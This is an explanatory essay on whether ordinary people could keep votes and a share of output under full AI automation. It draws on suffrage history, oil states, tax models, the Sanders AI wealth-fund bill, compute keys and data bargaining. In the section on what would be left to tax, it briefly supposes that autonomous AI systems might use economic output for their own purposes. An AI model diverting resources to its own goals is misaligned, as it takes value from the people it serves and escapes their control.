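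Suppose democracy would be worth 10 a year to the poor and a revolution would be worth 6. The rich are willing to pay the poor 10 in years when they threaten to revolt and nothing in other years. If the threat arises one year in ten, the poor can expect only about 1 a year in the long run, which is less than 6, so they will revolt unless they get the vote. If it arises nine years in ten, they can expect about 9, which is more than 6, so the rich can stay in power by paying. A working class that is always ready to revolt may therefore receive benefits instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck introduced a welfare state there in the 1880s, but Germany did not become a full democracy until 1919.

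Their best evidence comes from Britain, where Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he introduced the first reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park came a year before the second, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Redistribution followed, with taxes rising from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rising from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

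Grey was trying to persuade a reluctant Parliament, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger. A few cases also can't rule out other explanations. Acemoglu and Robinson circulated a correction to the paper in 2018, so it is safer to rely on later tests of the idea than on the details of their model.

It is hard to test mainly because nobody can observe how frightened an elite is. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, use revolutions in other countries as a proxy for that fear. When revolution spread through Europe in 1848, for example, the Danish king saw it coming and promised reforms before it reached Copenhagen. The paper compares voting rights in 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938 with 16 major revolutionary events, leaving out each country's own revolutions.

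Each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major voting reform that year by 75%, although such reforms were rare. The effect was larger in countries closer to the revolution. The result held when Aidt and Jensen accounted for the number of liberal authors in each country, to check whether the spread of liberal ideas explained it. They estimate that unmeasured factors would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

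This is fairly good evidence that fear of revolt helped to spread the vote. It is also mildly encouraging about full automation, because people don't need jobs to revolt. But in Aidt and Jensen's model, elites can also repress a revolt, and they do so when repression costs less than democracy would. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 2 a year forever, and they value each year at 90% of the one before. The total cost is then 20, so they will repress a revolt if they can do it for less. Automated surveillance and weapons could make repression much cheaper.

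Full automation could raise what democracy would cost the owners, because they would have far more property to lose, or lower it, because they might be so rich that they would hardly notice a tax. The historical evidence favors the more worrying possibility, that the cost would rise, since Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions abroad did less to extend the vote in countries with more inequality.

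Revolts also require coordination. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, argues that people are more likely to join a protest when they know that others have seen the same news and that those others know everyone else has seen it too. A crowded square or a single television channel gives them this knowledge, while personalized feeds don't. In Ova's model, people also get used to lower living standards, so a revolt is possible for only about four to nine years after a sharp fall. If the model is right, a decline spread over several decades might never provoke one. Ova bases these figures on research about how happiness adapts to change, not on direct tests of what makes people revolt.

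### Did workers win the vote by stopping production?

The sociologist Adaner Usmani disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about where the poor got their leverage. In *To Save Democracy, We Need Class Struggle* (excerpted on the history website Bunk), he argues that it came from their ability to disrupt the economic routines the rich depended on, not from the threat of a sudden uprising. The rich already have influence over any government because it needs them to invest. The poor can match this only by acting together, which is easier when they work in key industries, have scarce skills or share large workplaces. Economic development can move people into such jobs. Usmani's research attributes 150 years of democratic progress to this changing balance of power, according to Marxist Sociology's *democracy and the class struggle* (2019).

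Evelyne Huber and John Stephens make the related argument that development helps democracy when it strengthens organized workers and their allies. In the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy, they look back on the 1992 book in which they defended this view with Dietrich Rueschemeyer, and stress that the book is about the industrial age. If the power of organized labor did sustain democracy, we can't assume that democracy would survive in an economy that no longer needs human labor.

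Strikes and revolts are hard to separate in the historical record. In Sweden, demands for the vote led to a demonstration strike before the 1909 reform, and in November 1918 the upper classes saw workers' protests as the start of a revolution. These events fit both theories. Aidt and Jensen's results lean towards fear of revolution as the explanation, because industrialization explained little once they accounted for revolutions abroad. But they measured industrialization by agriculture's share of the economy, which is only a rough guide to whether workers could shut down a port or a railroad.

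Neither theory accounts for everyone who got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing attitudes. They think this was possible because giving women the vote moved little money from rich to poor. If they are right, people in power sometimes share it without being forced to, but mainly when they lose little by doing so.

Workers have also lost the vote while the economy still needed their labor, as when Italy, Germany and Austria became dictatorships between the world wars. Workers' economic leverage is therefore not enough to protect a democracy, even if losing that leverage would make democracy more fragile.

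Democracy does not guarantee people a larger share either. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that democracy's effect on inequality is ambiguous. Inequality sometimes even tends to rise after a country becomes democratic, for example when a few people own most of the land.

### Does oil wealth weaken democracy?

Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that don't need most people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even allowing for differences in income. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it makes a country richer without moving many people into the industrial and service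 jobs that might make them harder to control.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with each other can mislead if oil states had weak institutions before anyone found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed the same countries over time, using records back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

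Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the data in 2014 and agreed that oil might have done little harm before the 1970s, but they found a clear negative effect from about 1980. They attribute the change to governments gaining control of the industry in the 1970s, because foreign companies had taken most of the profits until then. If they are right, the effect of AI could also depend on who collects the income. Governments might become less responsive to voters if they received most of it, while a few companies might gain power over governments if they kept it.

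Oil states also differ greatly. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such generosity would last under AI, because a ruler who gave in to a threat could return to repression, and AI would make threats easier to detect.

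Norway is the most encouraging case. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. This suggests that an established democracy can stay democratic even with a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work.

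But Norway's government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, hospitals and ministries. Nobody has observed a democracy whose government could do without nearly everyone. The evidence from oil is therefore more relevant to an economy where AI supplies a third of public revenue than to one where it supplies almost everything.

### Retired people have power without working

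Retired people are a good counterexample to the idea that political power depends on being useful. They can't go on strike and are unlikely to start a revolution, yet they keep their pensions and their votes, which count as much as workers' votes. Britain introduced public pensions between 1906 and 1914, after many more people had gained the vote.

But retired people live among workers who have their own reasons to protect pensions. Most workers expect to retire, and many would have to support their parents if pensions stopped. A government that took the vote away from the old would alarm the people it relies on for taxes and soldiers. Voting can therefore protect people who don't work, as long as their right to vote is protected. Under full automation, almost everyone would be in the position of a retired person. A very large majority would favor generous payments, but no group of workers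 would be left to defend the majority's right to vote.

### Can institutions outlast the conditions that produced them?

Voting rights might survive after people lose the leverage that won them. People come to value democracy for its own sake, and courts, parties and officials have a stake in keeping it going. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that elites can't take back the vote, reasoning that it is difficult to exclude people once they have formed parties. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions are slow to change, but they think material incentives usually outweigh this in the long run.

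One example concerns weapons. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite of chariot warriors who could afford it dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary soldiers, and power became less concentrated. The same reasoning suggests that power would become concentrated again if AI made mass armies unnecessary. The example supports a prediction about the direction of this change but not its speed, and a delay of even a few generations would matter a great deal to the people alive during it.

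People have also lost political rights quickly. In 1850 France took the vote from 2.8 million men who had only just gained it, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed a year later. Representative government returned after France lost a war with Prussia in 1870 and Paris rose in revolt. In the past, people who lost their rights could often regain them because rulers eventually needed their cooperation or feared their anger. If production and policing were automated, a single loss of rights might be much harder to reverse.

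A more hopeful argument is that AI could make sharing very cheap. As with the minimum income in the automated economy, an owner might be able to keep everyone comfortable for a fraction of 1% of output. Women's suffrage suggests that powerful people can be generous when they have little at stake. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften the effects of inequality, but point out that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. They also doubt that any arrangement in which most people have no power would be stable for long.

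### Is policy the real cause?

Workers' current lack of bargaining power may have little to do with technology. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), the economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame slow wage growth in the United States on deliberate policy choices. They point to the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, and argue that people often invoke technology as a distraction. They think the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

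Differences between countries support the view that policy matters. Ova reports that in 2019 the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland had almost the same income inequality before taxes and benefits, with Gini coefficients between 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Ova's explanation is that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent a revolt. Differences in parties, unions and laws seem a likelier cause, since rich Finns seem unlikely to face so much more danger of revolution than rich Americans.

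Bivens and Zipperer may therefore be right about recent decades, but labor policy would lose most of its effect under full automation. Suppose better laws raised the workers' weight in Nash's formula from 30% to 70%. The workers' income would rise from 30 to 70 if neither side could produce alone, but only from 0.3 to 0.7 if the owners could produce 99 alone. If a law then forced employers to pay more than 1, they would hire nobody.

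Taxes don't have this limit, because a government can tax the 99 that owners produce alone as well as the 1 that workers add. Whether it does depends on who influences the government, and stronger unions would give people little influence once employers had stopped needing their work.

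## Can people secure a share once their work is not needed?

In 2026 workers can still strike and vote, so they could try to use that power to win a share of AI's output that outlasts it. If a plan justifies the share by what people contribute, the justification may fade as the contribution does. It also matters whether the plan leaves people with anything they can withhold if the other side stops paying.

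### The commitment problem

Suppose owners and workers together produce 100 a year, of which the workers get 50. Everyone expects machines to replace the workers in ten years. The workers offer to accept 30 a year for those ten years if the owners then pay them 10 a year for the next fifteen. The owners would save 200 and later pay 150. The workers would get back less than they gave up, but they would get it when they had no other income, so both sides could prefer the deal.

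But in year eleven, the owners could keep the 150, and the workers could no longer punish them by walking out. Workers who foresee this will refuse the deal and insist on 50 now. Economists call this a commitment problem. One side can't make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) raise the same worry about public payments, which a future government could withhold.

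The promise of a share is secure only if the owners would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A constitutional right makes the promise harder to break, because repealing such a right usually takes more than a simple majority and judges can strike down laws that violate it. But the right protects people only as long as officials obey the judges, and owners can use the same constitution to resist sharing.

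If ownership is already widely spread, people keep their shares unless someone acts to take them away, whereas a yearly payment may stop unless the legislature approves it again. Large shareholders might oppose such a seizure, since it would make their own shares less secure. But people can sell their shares, and the poorest would probably sell first. Banning sales would prevent this, but then people couldn't use their shares to raise money in an emergency.

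An agreement may also be easier to reach early, because nobody yet knows which companies will succeed. Founders might sign a windfall clause, a voluntary commitment to share exceptional profits, because they doubt they will ever make such profits. If they do, they will have a much stronger reason to back out.

Large promises are more tempting to break than small ones. In the automated economy, the minimum income of 20 costs about 0.2% of output once output reaches 100,000. A promise of half the output would cost about 250 times as much, so it would need far stronger protection.

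### What would be left to tax?

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. A higher rate takes more of each wage but also leads people to work less. If s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the maximum revenue as a fraction of output is

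s / (1 + εs)

The table sets ε at 0.5 for illustration.

| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

US taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of output. With these numbers, wage taxes alone couldn't raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29%.

Consumption taxes could take over, because people who live on income from machines also spend money. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If it doubles every price, someone with $1 million in savings can buy only what $500,000 would have bought before. Because the rate stays the same from year to year, people have no reason to spend sooner, so in Korinek and Lockwood's model the tax doesn't discourage investment. Evasion would limit how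 high the rate could go. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates.

Consumption taxes would also fail if people didn't consume most of what AI produces. A few owners who already had everything they wanted might reinvest nearly all their income, or autonomous AI systems might use the output for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax the AI capital itself. In the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best rate for this tax depends only on how impatient people are, and is about 4% a year.

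Suppose the capital is worth 1,000 and grows by 20% a year before tax. In the first year, a 4% tax on it pays people 48 and a 20% tax pays them 240. But the capital keeps growing under the lower tax and shrinks under the higher one, so by the tenth year the 4% tax pays more, 172 against 166. Under another standard assumption about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11%.

Governments could also tax rents, meaning returns beyond what was needed to attract an investment. Land and radio spectrum earn rents, and AI companies with few competitors may too. Taxing rents doesn't reduce production, but officials would have to distinguish rents from the reward for a risky bet that paid off. Mulligan's desert-based tax on AI companies might fall on some of the same income.

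None of these taxes depends on what people contribute, so their justification still holds under full automation. But the people who receive the money can withhold only their votes, and the model assumes a government able and willing to tax AI systems.

### Half of every large AI company

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the US public a stake while companies still need workers. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give a public fund 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The fund would get half of every class of shares,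 so founders could not give it only shares with few votes.

The bill authorizes Congress to pay out 5% of the fund's value each year, minus running costs. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, payments could start at more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. That wouldn't replace a wage. Paying each person $20,000 a year would take a fund of about $136 trillion, nearly twenty times the size of the proposed one.

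It may also be hard to turn shares into cash. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise cash (*Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose proposal the bill follows, think the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence (*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*). The fund would remain a powerful shareholder for years, but after the first sale it could no longer block a majority vote by itself. It could avoid selling by borrowing against its shares or using its votes to press for dividends.

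The tax would recur, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number. If it sold $100 million of new shares to investors, about half of that value would in effect go to the public, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected tax on existing capital does little economic harm, since the capital has already been built. But they consider it impractical because it looks like expropriation, and investors who have seen it once may expect it again. This is the commitment problem in reverse, since investors may doubt the government's promise not to repeat the tax.

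The case for the bill rests largely on the public's contribution to AI. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource that derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", and Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the models would be worthless without the public's data. Yet the money would go to people in the United States whether or not they had written anything, including children born after full automation, and not to foreigners whose work trained the same models. Covering later generations makes the scheme more durable than a royalty, but these eligibility rules need a further justification, such as equal citizenship.

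Individuals would neither own the shares nor vote with them. A seven-member commission would cast the votes and put representatives on company boards. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The public could therefore withhold its consent to a company's plans only through the commission. The payments would be less secure than the shares, because they would stop if Congress failed to approve them. Payments can also vary a lot even when a fund survives. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a precedent, paid each person $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

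Critics also object to the control the bill would give the government. The American Action Forum warns that representatives with the same goals on every board could lead competing companies to coordinate. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes this way, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce that. Avi-Yonah worries that voters would blame the government for harm done by companies it partly owned. He would prefer stricter regulation or a "golden share", a single share with special powers of control.

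The bill has one sponsor and has seen no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Congressional researchers have warned that companies or shareholders could challenge it under the Constitution, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax need not be in cash, because the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells in 1929. That precedent doesn't settle whether a government may take half of a company.

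President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, but as of June the White House had not said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them (Fortune, 2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that a voluntary deal would give the government non-voting shares, or a contract that this administration or the next could cancel.

### Would taxing AI hurt workers?

*The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026) argues that a tax that reduced investment in AI would make workers' future raises smaller. Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reasons that investment in AI gives workers better tools, which raise their pay. Spreadsheets, for example, freed accountants from adding up figures by hand so that they could do more valuable analysis. Michel adds that labor's share of national income, properly measured,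 has stayed around 70% for almost a century, and that real wages have risen by more than 40% since the 1990s.

This is a good argument about tools that people use. If a tax leads the bakery's owner to buy fewer ovens, each baker bakes less bread. But if it stops the owner from buying the robot, each baker's marginal product stays at 20 loaves instead of falling to 3. Korinek and Lockwood cite research in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that taxing technology that replaces workers can steer inventors towards technology that helps workers. They add that this steering stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

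Michel might be right about wages even under full automation, since they keep rising in some models. But wages would matter much less to people's incomes. In the earlier example, ten people earn $20 each in an economy that produces $200,000. A 1% tax on output would raise $200 per person, so they would have ten times their original income even if the tax reduced their wages to zero.

There is less disagreement about what to do now. Michel would rather tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them than tax the investment that creates them. Korinek and Lockwood also prefer consumption taxes at first, and advise against relying on taxes on computers and robots while most output still goes to human consumers. They would change this advice only when consumption taxes can no longer reach most of the economy, a case Michel doesn't consider.

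### Personal keys to compute

Hendrycks and colleagues want to distribute power as well as money. They suggest that a state give each citizen a unique key to a portion of compute. Only that citizen could activate the compute or lease it to someone else, which would give people leverage like workers who can refuse to work. A citizen's share wouldn't depend on past or present contribution. The proposal is meant to prevent wealth and authority from becoming too concentrated.

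Suppose citizens hold the keys to 30 of an economy's 100 units of compute, and output is proportional to the compute in use. If they all refused to lease, output would fall by 30%. One person's refusal would hardly matter, so keyholders would need something like a union. Those who live on the rent from their compute would also need savings to keep refusing for long.

Their leverage would shrink if companies built more compute without keys. With another 900 units, the same refusal would reduce output by only 3%. To prevent this, the law would have to require keys on a fixed fraction of all new compute, even after people had lost their other means of pressure. Chips also wear out, so even an unbreakable lock would protect people only until the owners replaced the hardware.

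The keys still have an advantage over a yearly payment. A government can end a payment by doing nothing, but a company that wanted to use locked chips without permission would have to break the lock or build new chips. That could give people time to respond, if the state that issued the keys couldn't cancel them.

### Bargaining over data

People who write articles or do research already have something to withhold. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that they have trouble using this leverage because competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more unit, and another copy of a text costs almost nothing. The paper proposes that organizations representing large groups of producers negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Like the two workers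 competing for one job, the producers would gain if they stopped undercutting each other.

Antitrust law can hinder collective bargaining because it often forbids competitors to agree on the terms they will accept. Vincent and colleagues ask governments for "safe harbors", rules that clarify what bargaining groups may legally do. They prefer bargaining to relying on regulation alone, partly because AI companies have so much political influence.

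This plan ties people's share most closely to what they contribute, but like wages, it gives them leverage only while their work is needed. A group can refuse to supply next year's articles but can't take back those that a company has already copied. If AI systems start doing their own reporting and research, refusing will do companies little harm. Vincent and colleagues argue that models need a constant supply of varied human work, and that people provide better data when they have a stake in the result. This is plausible while journalists and scientists still discover most of what is new. Under full automation, people might remain the best source on their own symptoms and tastes, but a company could learn a lot from a small sample and ignore everyone else.

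Data bargaining may therefore be most useful for acquiring a more lasting asset. A group of publishers could ask for shares in an AI company instead of an annual fee. They would still have an income when the company no longer needed their articles, but they would then depend on property law rather than on their power to withhold their work.

### Compute as a public resource

A government could also treat compute like water or electricity. Avi-Yonah recalls that American reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries developed the idea of the public utility, which let governments control prices, supervise companies and sometimes own them. They applied it to railroads and power, and eventually even to ice plants and milk. He suggests that AI may need similar treatment because it could do so much damage. For compute, this could mean limiting the prices that private data centers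 charge or putting data centers under public ownership.

The justification is that everyone depends on the service, so it doesn't matter who contributed. But a price limit doesn't help someone who has no money, so the government would also have to give people compute or an income. Unlike land, compute has to be built, and private investors would stop building it if a government took all the returns. The government could avoid this by taxing only rents or by building data centers itself.

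Citizens could have less to withhold under public ownership than with the keys. The government would control the supply, and a citizen who objected to its decisions could only vote or protest. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does its case rest on contribution? | What can people withhold? | What could end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and payments | No | Their votes | A legislature that stops paying |
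| Public fund with half the shares | Largely | Their votes, and consent to company decisions through the commission | A Congress that blocks payments or abolishes the fund |
| Keys to compute | No | Compute | New chips without keys |
| Data bargaining | Yes | New data | AI that can do without it |
| Compute as a public utility | No | Their votes | A government that ignores voters |

### Is owning capital enough?

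All of these arrangements face the objection that property doesn't protect people who have no other power. A share is an entry in a register, and a government with automated police could delete the entries that belong to ordinary people. It could do this without threatening large owners, just as France in 1850 took the vote from some men and let others keep it. Bostrom's plan to let people around the world buy shares in AI companies has the same weakness.

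The best argument that people can secure a share is that ownership can give them power as well as income. People with compute could use AI to watch officials, bring lawsuits and organize, which people with only a monthly payment may be unable to afford. Rival companies and states might also prefer reliable property rights to a fight over who gets everything. Ownership helps ordinary people only if they own enough to matter and act together, since a few owners with most of the compute could do the same things on a larger scale.

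Ownership would be safer if people also kept some power that didn't depend on what they owned. A country could, for example, allow only human soldiers and police officers to carry out certain orders. Even if the economy no longer needed anyone's work, they could refuse to help take away other people's property or votes. But machines might do these jobs more cheaply, and a country that feared its rivals would be tempted to drop the rule.
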